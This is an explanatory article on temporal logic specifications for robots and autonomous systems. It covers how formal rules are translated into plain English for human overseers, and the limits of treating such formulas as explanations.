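# Explaining an autonomous system's behaviour by translating its formal rules into plain language

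## Temporal logic and what an overseer has to check

Temporal logic is a family of mathematical languages for making statements about what happens over time, such as that a condition always holds or that one state lasts until another begins. Engineers use it to write formal specifications of what a system must or must not do. A robot or other autonomous system can receive these rules from its designers or learn them from examples of good behaviour. Because the operators of temporal logic resemble ordinary words ("always", "eventually", "until"), many researchers have proposed translating the formulas into plain language so that people can read what a system will do. This step is usually called back-translation, though some papers call it informalization. The translation is meant for an overseer, a person who must decide whether a system's plan or rules are acceptable.

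### From tenses to robots

The logician Arthur Prior began modern temporal logic in the 1950s, chiefly to reason more clearly about determinism and human freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), Prior drew heavily on the tenses of natural language. His operators therefore had English readings from the start. F stood for "it will at some time be the case that" and G for "it will always be the case that". Hans Kamp added "until" in his 1968 doctoral dissertation.

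Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, applied these ideas to computing. The classical methods for proving a program correct suited programs that take an input, compute and stop. An operating system is not supposed to stop, so its correctness depends on how it behaves while running, for instance on whether it grants every request that arrives. Pnueli focused on two kinds of property: invariance, where something holds throughout a run, and eventuality, where one situation guarantees that another will follow. He mentioned "robot driving programs" in passing as something the framework would cover, but his examples are all ordinary programs, and he left numerical deadlines aside. This work led to linear temporal logic (LTL), which deals with true-or-false facts along a sequence of steps.

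*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which can express deadlines and conditions on measured quantities. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, applies STL to electronic circuits, where a signal may have to settle below some level within a set time.

Researchers in robot planning adopted both languages because a robot's task is seldom just to reach a point. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe robots that must visit places in a certain order, meet deadlines, keep safe distances and react to requests. A formula can express all of these requirements, and software can work from it directly. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*,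 presented a framework that takes a model of the robot, a class of environments and a task written in a fragment of LTL, and automatically generates a controller with a guarantee that the robot can achieve the task. In a later review, *Synthesis for Robots*, Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) explain that such methods either produce a controller that is correct by construction or prove that the task is impossible. Readability is another attraction. In a set of lecture slides, Tumova lists "resemblance to natural language" among the reasons for using temporal logic, along with its richness and rigour.

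### The operators of LTL

The smallest unit of an LTL formula is the atomic proposition, a basic statement such as "the robot is in the kitchen". A trace records one possible run of the system by listing the atomic propositions that are true at each step. Tumova and colleagues use a floor plan with rooms including a kitchen, a lab and a meeting room. One trace of their robot begins {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}, {room, wifi}. The robot starts at the charging station in the lab, moves off it, goes to the kitchen and then to the meeting room, and stays within wifi range throughout these steps.

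Formulas combine atomic propositions with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →), and with four operators for time.

| Operator | Holds at step i of a trace exactly when | Literal English |
|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p holds at step i + 1 | "At the next step, p." |
| F p ("eventually") | p holds at some step j ≥ i | "Now or at some later step, p." |
| G p ("always") | p holds at every step j ≥ i | "Now and at every later step, p." |
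| p U q ("until") | q holds at some step j ≥ i, and p holds at every step from i up to but not including j | "Now or at some later step q, and at every step before that, p." |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at its first step. X and U are the only temporal operators needed, since F p is short for "true U p" and G p for "not F not p".

Some consequences are easy to miss. F sets no deadline, so a delivery next year satisfies it. U requires the second thing to happen eventually, so the encyclopedia's example "I will keep trying until I succeed", written as *try U succeed*, guarantees success, although a person who says the sentence does not. An "if … then" statement is true at any step where its "if" part is false. The order of operators also matters. GF kitchen means that at every step the robot is in the kitchen or will be there later, so it keeps coming back for ever,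 whereas FG kitchen means that from some step on it never leaves.

The modeller chooses what counts as a step. Tumova and colleagues start a new step whenever the set of true propositions changes, but they note that other researchers read the propositions at fixed intervals. The formula G(kitchen → X room) means "whenever the robot is in the kitchen, it is in the meeting room at the next step". Under the first convention, the robot may stay in the kitchen for an hour, as long as no other proposition changes in that time and the robot goes to the meeting room next. If the modeller reads the propositions once a second, the same formula requires the robot to be in the meeting room one second later.

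### Time windows in STL

STL replaces the true-or-false facts with comparisons on measured quantities, such as "the distance to the router is at most 5 metres", and treats time as continuous. Each operator has a time window [a,b], counted from the moment t at which the operator is evaluated.

| Operator | Holds at time t exactly when | Literal English |
|---|---|---|
| F[a,b] p | p holds at some time between t + a and t + b | "At some moment from a to b seconds from now, p." |
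| G[a,b] p | p holds at every time between t + a and t + b | "At every moment from a to b seconds from now, p." |
| p U[a,b] q | q holds at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and p holds from t until t′ | "At some moment from a to b seconds from now q, and from now until then, p." |

Definitions differ on whether "from t until t′" includes the moments t and t′ themselves. Tumova and colleagues require p at every moment from t up to but not including t′. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, also include t′, while Maler and Ničković exclude both t and t′. The difference hardly matters for most rules, but it does for "the door is closed U the door is open". Ye and Yin's definition requires the door to be closed and open at the same instant, so no trace satisfies the formula.

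One time window can be nested inside another. Maler and Ničković give the example of a circuit in which, after a trigger, |x| must fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The consequent is written F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1), where F[0,600] means "at some moment in the next 600 units" and G[0,300] means "throughout the 300 units from that moment". Because the 300 units may start as late as 600 units after the trigger, the whole episode can last 900 units.

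STL also has a measure, called robustness, of how strongly a run satisfies or violates a formula. Tumova writes "stay within 5 meters from the wi-fi router" as G(dist(robot, router) ≤ 5). The robustness of a run is then the smallest value of 5 minus the distance during that run. A robot whose farthest point is 4.2 metres from the router scores 0.8, and one that goes as far as 6 metres scores −1, which means it violates the rule.

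### A delivery rule, worked through

Suppose that a delivery robot works under this rule, with time in seconds:

G(pickup → F[0,120] delivered)

Word for word, this means, "At every moment, if a pickup happens at that moment, then at some moment from 0 to 120 seconds later a delivery happens." A more natural version is "Every pickup leads to a delivery within two minutes."

Suppose a log records pickups at 10 and 200 seconds and deliveries at 100 and 330 seconds. The "if … then" condition holds automatically at every moment without a pickup. It also holds at 10 seconds, because the delivery at 100 falls within the window from 10 to 130. It fails at 200 seconds, because the window runs from 200 to 320 and the next delivery comes at 330, ten seconds too late. Since G requires the condition to hold at every moment, this one failure means the whole trace violates the rule.

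The verdict depends on treating "delivered" as a momentary event. An engineer might instead have connected the proposition to a status flag that turns true when the first parcel arrives and stays true. Then "delivered" already holds at 200 seconds, so the second pickup meets its condition immediately and the late run passes. Maler and Ničković add operators to STL for the instant when a signal rises or falls, so that engineers can refer to events as well as lasting states.

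The rule also allows some runs that its author may not have had in mind. If the robot picks up parcels at 10 and 50 seconds and makes a single delivery at 100, that delivery falls within both time windows, so the run satisfies the rule even though one parcel is still on board. A robot that never picks anything up also satisfies the rule.

### Checking a run and judging a rule

Checking that log took arithmetic, so a program could check millions of logs the same way. Engineers call this monitoring. It finds faults in the runs that occurred, but Maler and Ničković state explicitly that it does not guarantee correctness. Testing has the same limit because it covers only finitely many inputs, according to *Intent Formalization* (2026).

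Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, ideally in all its possible runs. In *Specification*, Rozier separates the formula φ, which describes the required behaviour, from the model M, which describes how the system works. A model checker, which searches the possible runs of M for one that violates φ, can determine whether the two match without any human reading the formula. But as Rozier notes, using the old programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out", the answer is only as good as φ.

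Whether φ was the right thing to require is a matter of validation, which means checking that the specification, or the system, is what people wanted. The glossary of *Software is infrastructure* (2025) ties validation to user expectations and to building the right product. Earlier work that *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses goes further and separates validating the requirements from validating the finished system. An overseer who reads a robot's rules in English, before the robot has done anything, is validating requirements. No algorithm can take over the whole of that job, because what people wanted is not written down anywhere in mathematical form. (If it were, one would use that as the specification.)

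The overseer's task also differs from the log exercise in its logical form. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, define it precisely for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. A set of rules is valid if and only if every plan that satisfies the rules wins the game. The rules are invalid if some plan obeys them and still allows a loss, or if no plan can obey them. MIT News (2023) phrased the question for a general audience as "If the robot follows these rules exactly, does it always win?"

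An overseer can therefore reject a set of rules after finding one bad run that the rules allow, but accepting the rules requires confidence in every run they allow, including runs that nobody has thought of. With only two atomic propositions and ten steps, there are 2²⁰ different traces, a little over a million. The laws of physics exclude many of them, and people can reason about whole classes of runs at once, but that is a different activity from following one run step by step.

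### Safety and liveness

Specialists divide requirements into safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). In capture the flag, avoiding the opposing players is a safety requirement, and reaching the flag and bringing it home is a liveness requirement. According to the lecture slides *Defining Liveness*, any violation of a safety requirement can be recognised at an identifiable point in the run, while a liveness requirement can still be met after any partial run.

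Without its deadline, the delivery rule is G(pickup → F delivered), a liveness requirement. No finite log can refute it, since the robot could still deliver the parcel later. The 120-second window turns the rule into a safety requirement, because in the example the violation is final at 320 seconds. An overseer who wants to be able to detect violations therefore has good reason to ask for a specific time limit.

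An overseer judging rules in advance has to look for different problems in the two kinds. According to the newsletter Computer Things, a system satisfies all its safety properties if it "just sits there and does nothing". This is true of plain prohibitions but not of every safety property, since a robot that sits still with a parcel on board breaks the two-minute rule. A robot given the rules "never enter the stairwell" and "never touch a person" can obey both by staying in its charging station. An overseer who looks only for dangers will find none, and may not notice that the rules don't require the robot to deliver any parcels.

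### From intent to the reader's conclusion

Back-translation puts an English sentence between the formula and the overseer. This makes four steps: what somebody intended, the formula, the English sentence, and the conclusion the overseer draws from it. Any one of them can be wrong even if the other three are sound. Whether the system obeys its formula is a separate question, which verification or synthesis addresses.

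The intent may be incomplete. Somebody who wants parcels delivered "promptly" may never have decided between two minutes and five, or considered what should happen when the recipient is out. Ye and Yin distinguish the intent, its wording and the formula, and note that people routinely leave out thresholds and triggering conditions that they would supply at once if they saw the consequences. When an AI system writes the robot's program from an informal request, it may also misread the task at the outset. *AeroEval* (2026) notes that in AI-generated drone missions this misunderstanding can precede any property that a verifier might check.

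The formula may not match the intent. In one of Ye and Yin's examples, a user asks for a projector blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes, and a language model produces F[0,300] blind_closed, which holds even if the blind is closed for only an instant in that time. The correct operator was G. Experts also make mistakes. In *Synthesis of LTL Formulas from Natural Language Texts*, Brunello, Montanari and Reynolds (2019) illustrate LTL with a lift whose light turns red after someone presses the button and stays red until the lift arrives and the doors open. Their formula has the form p → X(q U (s ∧ v)). Because it has no G in front, it applies only to a press at the first step of the run, not to later ones.

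Software can catch some of these faults. Rozier recommends testing whether a formula and its negation are each satisfiable, since a formula that no trace satisfies forbids everything and one that every trace satisfies forbids nothing. Another test, for vacuity, checks for parts of a formula that make no difference, such as a rule about pickups for a robot that can never pick anything up. Neither test would flag the blind formula, which is satisfiable but expresses the wrong requirement.

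Fidelity is the degree to which an English translation allows and forbids the same traces as the formula. Brunello and colleagues consider translating from formula to English relatively easy, because a program can parse the formula and attach words to its parts. The translation can still be wrong if an English word has several senses, or if a human translator helpfully writes what the formula was meant to say. Tumova and colleagues, for example, give their floor-plan robot a formula that ends in ¬G epoxy, and explain in English that the robot must avoid the epoxy floor. But ¬G epoxy requires only that the robot be off the epoxy for at least one step, so a robot that crosses the epoxy daily satisfies it. They evidently wanted G ¬epoxy, which requires the robot to be off the epoxy at every step.

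That slip shows why faithful translation matters for oversight. The English matches the intent but not the formula, so an overseer who read it would mistakenly approve the formula, which is the rule a planner would use. A clumsy literal translation, "at some step the robot is not on the epoxy floor", would have exposed the mistake to a careful reader.

Finally, the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful sentence. Comprehension is a reader's ability to draw correct conclusions about behaviour from what is shown. Siu argues in MIT News that precise semantics and being interpretable to humans "are not the same thing", although many papers hold that formal rules are more or less inherently interpretable. For example, an overseer can understand every word of the delivery rule, "at every moment, if a pickup happens at that moment, then at some moment from 0 to 120 seconds later a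 delivery happens", picture a robot carrying one parcel at a time, and conclude that each parcel will arrive within two minutes. A robot that picks up two parcels and makes only one delivery can also satisfy the rule, but the reader has to think of that case.

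## The view that a formal rule is already an explanation

Many researchers hold that a temporal-logic rule describing a system's behaviour already explains it, and that anyone who wants English can get it by replacing the symbols with words. Camacho and McIlraith (2019) are the most open about this. *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* states as "a premise of this paper" that LTL is more interpretable than automata or other formal languages, and illustrates this by replacing the operators with words, as in "Always have-key" and "Eventually at-home".

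Others make the same claim in passing. In *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (2019), Li, Serlin and colleagues used rules in a language "very similar to plain English" to train two robots to make and serve hot dogs. In *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (2020), Ghosh and Neider chose LTL to explain neural networks partly because it "can easily be translated into plain English". Corso and Kochenderfer write in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that STL has a natural-language description "that is easily understood". In *Interpretable Policies from Formally-Specified Temporal Properties* (2020), DeCastro, Leung and colleagues simply "posit" that an STL rule with its numbers left blank is human-interpretable.

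### The case for formulas

A serious argument for this view is that every symbol in a formula has a stated meaning, unlike the numbers deep inside a neural network. The semantics are also exact, so if a person and a program apply the same formula to the same run and reach different verdicts, one of them has made a mistake. Two people can reasonably read the same English paragraph differently.

Formulas are also built from smaller parts, much as sentences are. Li and colleagues define "grasped" once, to mean that the open gripper eventually reaches the object and eventually closes, but not before it gets there. They can then use "grasped" as a single word in longer formulas.

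The view also draws on a contrast between formulas and automata, the diagrams of states and transitions that many earlier methods produced. Ghosh and Neider write that an automaton describes how to compute a set of acceptable sequences but not what that set is. Automata also tend to be big. In Camacho and McIlraith's experiments, the formula p U q over three atomic propositions corresponds to an automaton with three states and 24 transitions. For a neural network that checks whether brackets balance, Ghosh and Neider's program LEXR never needed a formula with more than eight parts, while an earlier method produced automata that averaged 44 states or more.

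All of this is true of formulas as a notation, but how much an overseer can learn from a formula also depends on how the rule came to be connected to the system.

### Controllers built from rules

When software builds the controller from the rule, as in the framework of Kress-Gazit and colleagues, an overseer can use the rule to predict what the robot will do, but only if the robot and its environment match the engineers' assumptions. D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues stress in *Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments* that such methods depend critically on valid models of the environment, and that engineers cannot avoid simplifying assumptions.

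The assumptions often sit inside the formula. Suppose a robot has to patrol two rooms with a door between them. No controller can do that if the door stays shut for ever, so the engineer writes

GF door_open → (GF room1 ∧ GF room2)

or, in English, "If the door keeps opening, the robot keeps visiting both rooms." A run in which the door jams satisfies this rule whatever the robot does. So does a run in which the robot itself holds the door shut, because that makes the "if" part false. An overseer who hears only "the robot patrols both rooms" has lost the part of the rule that matters most on a bad day.

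### Rules that only set the reward

The behaviour of Li and colleagues' hot-dog robots is less directly connected to their rule. In English, the cooking rule is to turn on the grill, put a sausage on it, go to the home position, wait five minutes, put the sausage in the bun, apply ketchup, turn off the grill and go home again. Software converts the formula into an automaton with 22 nodes and 43 edges, and each edge has a condition for moving on to the next stage. At every moment, the program uses the highest robustness among the outgoing edges' conditions as the reward. The robots then learn from this reward by trial and error in simulation.

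The formula therefore describes what earned a reward. Li and colleagues did not formally verify the learned policy. They ran each policy 30 times with the plates and ketchup in random positions and counted how often it satisfied the rule. The robot succeeded less often at applying ketchup than at the other steps, so "then apply ketchup" describes its training goal but predicts its behaviour only imperfectly.

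They treat the safety rules differently. A function h is positive as long as the robot is inside the safe region, and at each step the controller adds the smallest correction to the learned action that ensures

h(next state) > (1 − α) · h(current state)

for a fixed α between 0 and 1. If h starts positive it stays positive. It did so throughout training, while a comparison robot without the correction strayed outside. The guarantee assumes linear dynamics, and the real arm has to follow the planned path closely. Still, it is much stronger than anything behind the cooking steps. In English, "make a hot dog and never leave the safe region" gives no hint that its two halves have such different backing.

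### Inferring a rule from runs

Often there is no rule to begin with. Somebody has a working system, records what it does, and looks for a formula that fits. Camacho and McIlraith illustrate this with runs over three propositions. To make their example concrete, let p mean that a robot is carrying a parcel, q that the parcel has arrived, and r that the robot is at its charging station. Six of their runs then look like this:

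| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| carrying | carrying | arrived | good |
| carrying | arrived | – | good |
| carrying, charging | arrived | – | good |
| carrying | charging | arrived | bad |
| carrying | charging | – | bad |
| charging | arrived | – | bad |

The program searches for the smallest formula that is true of every good run and false of every bad one. It starts with formulas of size 1, which are single propositions or their negations. "Carrying" is true at the start of all the good runs but also of two bad ones, and no other formula of that size works either. At size 2, "eventually arrived" wrongly accepts the fourth run, and "not charging at the next step" misclassifies only the last. At size 3, the program finds *carrying U arrived*, which fits all six runs.

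For each size n, the program turns the question "is there a formula of size n that fits?" into a large puzzle in true-or-false logic, instead of trying the candidates one at a time. Some constraints make the n pieces fit together into a grammatical formula. Others apply the definitions of the operators, step by step, to each recorded run, so that the formula is true on the good runs and false on the bad ones. A standard solver either finds a solution, from which the program reads off the formula, or proves that none exists, in which case the program moves on to n + 1.

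In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of such methods, Neider and Roy (2025) point out that the task is trivial unless the formula has to be small, because a formula can simply list the places where the good and bad runs differ. Such a formula fits the data but reveals no pattern. Having only good runs causes another problem, because the smallest formula that fits them is "true", which every possible run satisfies. One remedy they describe is to set a size limit and look for a formula that fits the runs and is so strict that no other fitting formula within the limit implies it.

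The result is a summary of the recorded runs. "The robot carries the parcel until it arrives" fits six of them, but the method does not prevent the robot from dropping the parcel on the seventh. Even with six short runs, it is easy to misjudge what the formula allows. Camacho and McIlraith's figure also lists a one-step run, in which q and r are true, as bad. But under their own definition, p U q accepts that run because q is true at the first step, so there are no earlier steps at which p must be true. This is a natural mistake for anyone who hears "p until q" and assumes that p must come first.

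A formula can also fit perfectly without describing the behaviour. In a larger experiment, Camacho and McIlraith simulated four agents that each shipped five orders in a different fixed sequence, and had the program learn formulas that tell one agent from the rest. Most of the formulas had size 3. One that scored perfectly translates as "The agent does not ship order 5 until four stacks are available." They note that such formulas separate the target behaviour from the others but do not describe it. An overseer who read this one would know a habit that distinguishes the agent, but not its shipping sequence. Lequen (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning*, more carefully calls formulas learned in a similar way "(partial) descriptions of an agent's policy".

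### What LEXR guarantees

Ghosh and Neider try to measure how well an inferred rule fits. Their method, LEXR, explains recurrent neural networks that read a sequence one item at a time and then accept or reject it. The user writes a query in LTL to pick out the sequences of interest. The formula should accept exactly those sequences that match the query and that the network accepts. A learner proposes the smallest formula that fits the examples so far, and a verifier tests it on random sequences. Any sequence the formula gets wrong becomes a new example for the learner, and the loop stops when a whole batch of tests finds no errors.

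In round i the verifier draws

r = (1/ε)(i · ln 2 − ln δ)

sequences, rounded up. Ghosh and Neider set both ε and δ to 0.05, which means 74 sequences in the first round and 88 in the second. A formula that is wrong on a fraction ε or more of all sequences passes r independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^r, which is no more than δ/2^i. Adding this up over all the rounds gives at most δ. So if LEXR stops by itself, then with probability at least 95% its formula is wrong on fewer than 5% of sequences. This is what "probably approximately correct" means: "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

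The percentage applies to the distribution the verifier samples from. The theorem holds for any distribution, but a guarantee obtained on random test sequences doesn't carry over to what a robot meets in a hospital corridor. The guarantee also doesn't weight errors by severity, so the remaining 5% might contain every dangerous run.

The definition of the error allows a worse failure. Suppose an overseer asks about a rare situation, and fewer than 5% of the random sequences both match the query and are accepted by the network. The formula "false", which means that the network accepts no such sequence, is then wrong on fewer than 5% of sequences and meets the guarantee. The overseer can therefore get a certified answer of "this never happens" about a rare hazard that does happen. A user can avoid this by drawing more of the tests from the rare situation, but has to know to do so.

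The loop may also fail to finish, because a network can behave in ways that LTL cannot express. LEXR timed out after 400 seconds on three of the twelve bracket queries, and the formulas it had by then were about 54% accurate on average.

With those limits, the method did find real faults. One network had learned to recognise valid email addresses and scored 99.97% on about 3,800 random test strings. LEXR showed that it accepted some addresses that begin with a digit, which the rules of the exercise forbid. Here a formula led the researchers to an error that ordinary testing had missed, and that is a good argument for formulas as tools for engineers. (Ghosh and Neider explain this particular formula as requiring a dot in the fifth position. It has five "next" operators, which, counted from the first character, lead to the sixth.)

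### Short formulas that are hard to read

Ghosh and Neider measure readability by size, the number of distinct subformulas, on the principle that smaller is easier. They acknowledge that researchers do not all agree on a definition, but describe this one as a general trend in the literature. One of their own results shows how little it can capture. They trained a network on sequences of the letters a, b and c in which b immediately follows every a. LEXR found that the network had learned something slightly different:

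G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c))

Word for word, this formula means, "At every step, it is true that from the next step c holds until b holds, until b or c holds." Few people could say what that allows. By the definitions, steps with b or c satisfy the inner condition automatically, and each a must be followed by zero or more c's and then a b. So the formula is equivalent to G(a → X(c U b)), or "After every a there may be some c's, and then there must be a b." Both formulas have size 7, so minimising size does not favour the second.

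Numbers in a rule create further difficulties. To sort the behaviour of simulated drivers into "severe" and "benign" from the point of view of the car behind, DeCastro and colleagues wrote the form of each rule by hand and had a program fit the thresholds to recorded traffic. The severe rule is met if at some moment the gap is at most one threshold, at some moment the lead car's speed minus the follower's is at most a second, and at some moment the lead car's acceleration is at most a third. They explain this as a preference for collisions or near-collisions that the driver behind could perhaps have avoided.

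DeCastro and colleagues give no units for the gap's fitted threshold of 91.36, but if it is in metres, two cars 90 metres apart count as close enough. The three moments also need not coincide, so the lead car might brake hard long before another car gets near it. The benign rule is supposed to keep the distance high at all times, yet its fitted minimum is −3.75, which would let the cars overlap. The program may have worked with rescaled data, but the rules as printed differ considerably from their English descriptions, and an overseer who had only the descriptions could not tell. DeCastro and colleagues caution that the fit is valid only near the training data, and they leave the tension between expressive and readable formulas for future work.

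### Learners that put questions to a person

Researchers continue to work on learning temporal rules, and to claim that such rules are already explanations. Neider and Roy attribute the interest in LTL to its "dual benefits", precision and interpretability. *Explainable and Verifiable Learning*, a University of Illinois research group's page updated in February 2026, still lists inferring a policy's objectives as a temporal-logic specification among the group's ways of explaining autonomous agents. The technical progress has been in learning rules faster, tolerating mislabelled runs, and requiring less from the user.

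Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, is a recent example. Their program keeps a pool of formulas that fit the labels so far, finds a run on which two of them disagree, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. In their main illustration the user wants a robot to deliver each object before picking up another:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

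This excludes the case from the earlier delivery rule in which one delivery satisfies the deadline for two pickups. The program shows the user this case as the run "pickup, pickup, deliver". The user rejects it, and the program drops the looser candidate formula. It reaches the right formula after 16 labelled runs, or 20 if the user gives no verbal hint. Across 36 test formulas, it always found the target when it compared all the candidates, and it needed fewer than seven questions on average beyond ten initial runs.

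The "user" in these experiments was a simulation that never mislabelled a run. If a real person mislabelled one, the program would discard the correct formula, because it discards every formula that conflicts with a label. The resulting rule describes what the user wants, and somebody still has to make a system obey it. Roy and Huang mention that researchers now use temporal logic to verify systems including robots, machine-learning systems and "agentic frameworks".

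They also explain why their program, unlike older methods, never shows users a formula to check. Non-experts, they write, "cannot be expected to assess" whether a learned specification captures their intentions precisely. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's opening lines, where they call temporal logic "compact and interpretable". If they are right about non-experts, an overseer without training cannot do the job that the formula, as an explanation, is supposed to make possible.

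### An audit of the claim

Siu and colleagues checked how often researchers had tested the claim before making it. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for work from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". The search returned 38 results, and in 25 of them the researchers claimed that people can interpret formal specifications.

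They scored each of the 25 papers on two scales. On the first, a paper earned one point for citing social-science research to show that its method suits human readers, and a second point for building that research into its algorithm. Three papers earned one point and none earned two. The other scale had a single point, for an experiment in which people other than the authors interpreted the specifications, and no paper earned it.

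The audit is small. It used one database and one set of search terms, stops in 2022, and would miss a paper that called its rules "human-readable" but used none of the three terms. An untested claim may also still be true. But 25 out of 25 is striking for a claim that titles and abstracts give as a reason to use the method.

Siu and colleagues also found that authors usually write the English in such papers by hand for the publication. Siu and colleagues quote one machine-learned rule that includes the condition G[470,491](z < 1.69). It is easy to translate this literally as "At every moment from 470 to 491, z is below 1.69." The translation is faithful, but a reader who doesn't know the system learns almost nothing from it.

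Part of the disagreement is about what "interpretable" means. According to Siu and colleagues, people in formal methods seem to call a specification interpretable when its numbers have meanings attached and it isn't too long. Siu and colleagues start from a different definition, based on whether a system's behaviour matches what a person expects. A rule can easily meet the first definition even if nobody can predict the system's behaviour from it.

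### What the claim's holders can reply

Camacho and McIlraith's premise is that a formula is easier to understand than an automaton or a neural network, and nobody in this dispute has refuted it. People judged rules poorly in Siu and colleagues' experiment, but no group worked from an automaton or a neural network, and such a group might have done even worse. It would be surprising if "p until q" were harder to understand than an automaton with 24 transitions.

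Many of these papers were also written for engineers. Li and colleagues used their rule to find out why training was slow. They tested the robot at each stage of the automaton, found that it took a long time to learn to flip the grill switch, and traced this to a reward that comes only once the switch has moved. That kind of understanding does not require foreseeing every run the rule allows. Siu and colleagues accept that experts in the language and the system can probably interpret formulas to some degree, but note that even experts have little practice in validating them by hand.

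A formula is also useful to programs. Corso and Kochenderfer searched for STL descriptions of traffic behaviour that makes a simulated self-driving car crash. In the left-turn scenario, runs that matched their best descriptions produced at least ten times as many crashes as runs from the baseline method, a test that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the descriptions.

These replies make a good case for engineers and software using formulas. But they don't show that an overseer who reads a robot's rules will know what the robot may do, which is close to what most of the papers claim. The defenders also point out that some of the difficulty comes from how a formula is written and could be removed. The rule about a, b and c was baffling in one form and fairly clear in another of the same size. Despite their criticism, Siu and colleagues list rewriting specifications into equivalent forms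 that suit human readers among the ideas worth testing.

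## The view that fixed rules can turn formulas into readable English

Brunello and colleagues regard translating a formula into readable English as relatively easy, and only the opposite direction, from free English to LTL, as an open problem. If they are right, a program can do the translation into English. Some systems built on this view accept any formula and translate it piece by piece. Others restrict which formulas an engineer may write, so that each one comes with a ready-made sentence.

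### From formula to tree to sentence

A piece-by-piece translator first parses the formula into a tree. In the delivery rule G(pickup → F[0,120] delivered), G is at the top, the "if … then" is below it, and the atomic propositions are at the bottom. Somebody has to supply a phrase for each atomic proposition, because the formula doesn't define "pickup". The program then works upwards, putting the finished phrases into a template for each operator.

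| Part of the tree | Source of the words | English so far |
|---|---|---|
| pickup | dictionary | "a pickup happens" |
| delivered | dictionary | "a delivery happens" |
| F[0,120] delivered | template for F | "at some moment from 0 to 120 seconds later, a delivery happens" |
| pickup → … | template for → | "if a pickup happens, then at some moment …" |
| G(…) | template for G | "at every moment, if a pickup happens, then …" |

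The program repairs the wording last. It can safely replace "at every moment, if" with "whenever", and a window that starts at zero with "within", which gives "Whenever a pickup happens, a delivery happens within 120 seconds." *DeepSTL* (2021) describes a translator of this type for STL that builds the atomic propositions first, then adds adverbs and adjusts verb tenses to suit the temporal operators. It uses a few fixed templates for forms that engineers seldom write.

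The attraction of this method is that one can argue for its fidelity rule by rule. If every template means the same as its operator, and the reader can tell which words belong together, then the whole sentence means the same as the formula. The program also can't quietly correct an engineer's mistake, as the English explanation of the floor-plan robot's epoxy rule did. (A neural translator needs instructions to behave like this. The prompt in *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) tells a language model not to add or drop conditions.)

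English has no parentheses to show which words belong together, so a direct translation of a formula can be ambiguous. *Formal Specifications from Natural Language* (2022) gives the example G(a ∧ b), whose direct translation, "Globally a holds and b holds", could also mean (G a) ∧ b, in which b has to hold only at the start. The paper's grammar therefore treats simple and complex operands differently, with wording for the complex ones that makes clear the operator applies to everything that follows.

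A literal translation of a formula can be ambiguous, as *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) shows. The researchers gave a simulated robot a rule against shoplifting and, for comparison with their own method, used a literal translator to put the rule into English. In the translation, the robot must, for every thing, "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought ...". If a reader takes "not" to cover only the leaving, the rule requires the robot to stay in the shop for ever, holding goods that it hasn't bought.

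### What nesting does to the English

Even with the scope marked correctly, a deep formula makes a bad sentence. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, start from a requirement for a lift: between a call at a floor and the doors opening there, the lift may arrive at that floor at most twice. Let *away* mean that the lift is not at the floor and its doors are shut, and *there* that it is at the floor with its doors shut. Their LTL formula is then

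G((call ∧ F open) → (away U (open ∨ (there U (open ∨ (away U (open ∨ (there U (open ∨ (¬atfloor U open))))))))))

A template translator would produce something like "Whenever somebody calls the lift and its doors open then or later, it is away until either the doors open or it is there until either the doors open or it is away until either the doors open or it is there until either the doors open or it is away until the doors open."

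The sentence is faithful on one way of grouping the words, but it leaves out the useful part of the requirement, "at most twice". No symbol in the formula means "twice". The number comes from how often *there* occurs in the chain, so a program that translates one operator at a time misses it, and repairing the grammar afterwards won't restore it.

Most requirements have shallower formulas than the lift example. Bögli, Rohani and colleagues formalised 89 requirements from SpaceWire, a communication standard for spacecraft, in *Temporal Logics Meet Real-World Software Requirements* and measured the height of each formula's tree. The average was 3.0 for formulas with a single "always" and about 4.4 for the rest, compared with 12 for the lift formula. Literal translation may therefore be tolerable for many rules, though the shoplifting rule shows that even a shallow formula can translate badly.

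### Patterns with a sentence attached

Dwyer and colleagues started from the requirements that people actually write. They defined eight patterns, including absence (something never happens), universality (something always holds), response (one thing always leads to another) and precedence (one thing happens only after another). Each pattern combines with one of five scopes, which specify the part of the run it applies to: all of it, before some event, after it, between two events, or after one event until another. An engineer looks up the prepared formula for the chosen combination and fills in the atomic propositions.

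Here is the precedence pattern for a hospital robot that needs a nurse's permission to enter a ward. The English uses fixed wording from later work on the patterns.

| Scope | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Global | "Globally, it is always the case that if the robot enters the ward, then a nurse previously gave permission." | F enter → (¬enter U (permit ∧ ¬enter)) |
| Between | "Between leaving its dock and returning to it, it is always the case that …" | G((leave ∧ F return) → (¬enter U (permit ∨ return))) |
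| After–until | "After leaving its dock until returning to it, it is always the case that …" | G(leave → ((¬enter U (permit ∨ return)) ∨ G ¬enter)) |

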